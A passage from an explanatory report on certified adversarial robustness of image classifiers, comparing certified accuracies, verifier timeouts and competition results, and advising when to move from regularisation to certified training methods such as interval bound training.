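| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Accuracy at radius 2/255 has improved a lot since 2018, when the best single network that Xiao and colleagues could cite had 53.9% certified and 68.3% clean accuracy. For 8/255, they cite a network with 35.2% certified and 54.2% clean accuracy, measured on 500 images at a slightly smaller radius, and the figures eight years later are nearly the same.

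The 66.0% is also close to the 67.49% that Zhang and Sun calculated as the most any classifier could achieve. Since 6.6% of the images are undecided, this network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.6%. Even if only a quarter of the undecided images turned out to be robust, that would refute the limit.

These accuracies may be a little too high. Researchers in this field commonly tune on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main comparison to keep their results comparable. When they tuned on a validation set instead, every frontier on CIFAR-10 was worse. Part of that drop may come from setting aside a fifth of the training images.

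Even networks trained for certification can be slow to verify. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries behind the table, after spending more than 800 hours of computing time on them. The timeouts affected the wide network at 2/255 most. Its certified accuracy is lower than the normal network's, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, so it may well be the more robust of the two.

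Ladner and colleagues included 60 queries about these networks as a benchmark in the 2026 competition, with six hours in total. α,β-CROWN won the competition again. Vibecheck, a new verifier that its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second, and NeuralSAT dropped from second to fourth. The rankings can change within a year, so a network whose verification times out today is worth retrying with next year's verifiers.

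A longer time limit can bring little benefit. Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 and found the same frontiers, while the verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours. They argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of raising the limit to gain a few more proofs.

*Veriphi* (2026) seems to point the other way, as it found that attack-based training certified better than interval training on CIFAR-10 at small radii. The small radii help explain this result, because certified accuracy approaches clean accuracy as the radius approaches zero, and interval training usually lowers clean accuracy more. An attack-trained network with higher clean accuracy must therefore also have higher certified accuracy at some small enough radius, provided that the verifier can finish. The size of the difference also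 depends on how well the interval-trained network was tuned, and Kaulen and colleagues showed that such networks were often poorly tuned in earlier papers.

The result may not hold at the usual radii. At 2/255, Xiao and colleagues' attack-trained network reached 45.5% certified accuracy with L1 regularization and pruning, 20 points below the best network in the table. Melis and colleagues' attack-trained network had almost no certified accuracy. The best methods at 2/255 combine attacks with interval bounds.

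### When to change method

Once an ordinary regulariser has been tuned, running an attack and the verifier on validation images gives bounds on the network's true robust accuracy on those images. The lower bound is $c$, the share of images proved robust. The upper bound is $c+u$, where $u$ is the share that the verifier leaves undecided and on which the attack fails.

If $c$ already meets the requirement, the ordinary regulariser is enough. This is realistic for small control networks and very small radii. For example, Le and Cao's MNIST networks, trained with only weak weight decay, averaged 82% certified at a radius of 0.006. At a radius of 0.1 on MNIST or 2/255 on CIFAR-10, relying on the regulariser alone is not realistic, and training should include attacks or bounds from the start.

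If the requirement lies between $c$ and $c+u$, the network may be robust enough even though the verifier can't prove it. An L1 penalty and pruning of small weights are good first steps, since both take little computation and reduce accuracy by almost nothing. If too many images are still undecided, the next step is to add a stability or consistency loss. For Xiao and colleagues' first MNIST network, the verifier proved 19% of images robust, and up to 96% could have been. The L1 penalty and pruning alone raised the proved share above 90%.

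If the requirement is above $c+u$, no verifier and no amount of sparsity can meet it with this network, because too many images already have counterexamples. Without the stability loss, Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network could not have exceeded 31.3% at 8/255. Reaching 35% at that radius requires certified training, and plain interval training is a reasonable starting point. At 2/255, SABR or MTL-IBP is the better choice.
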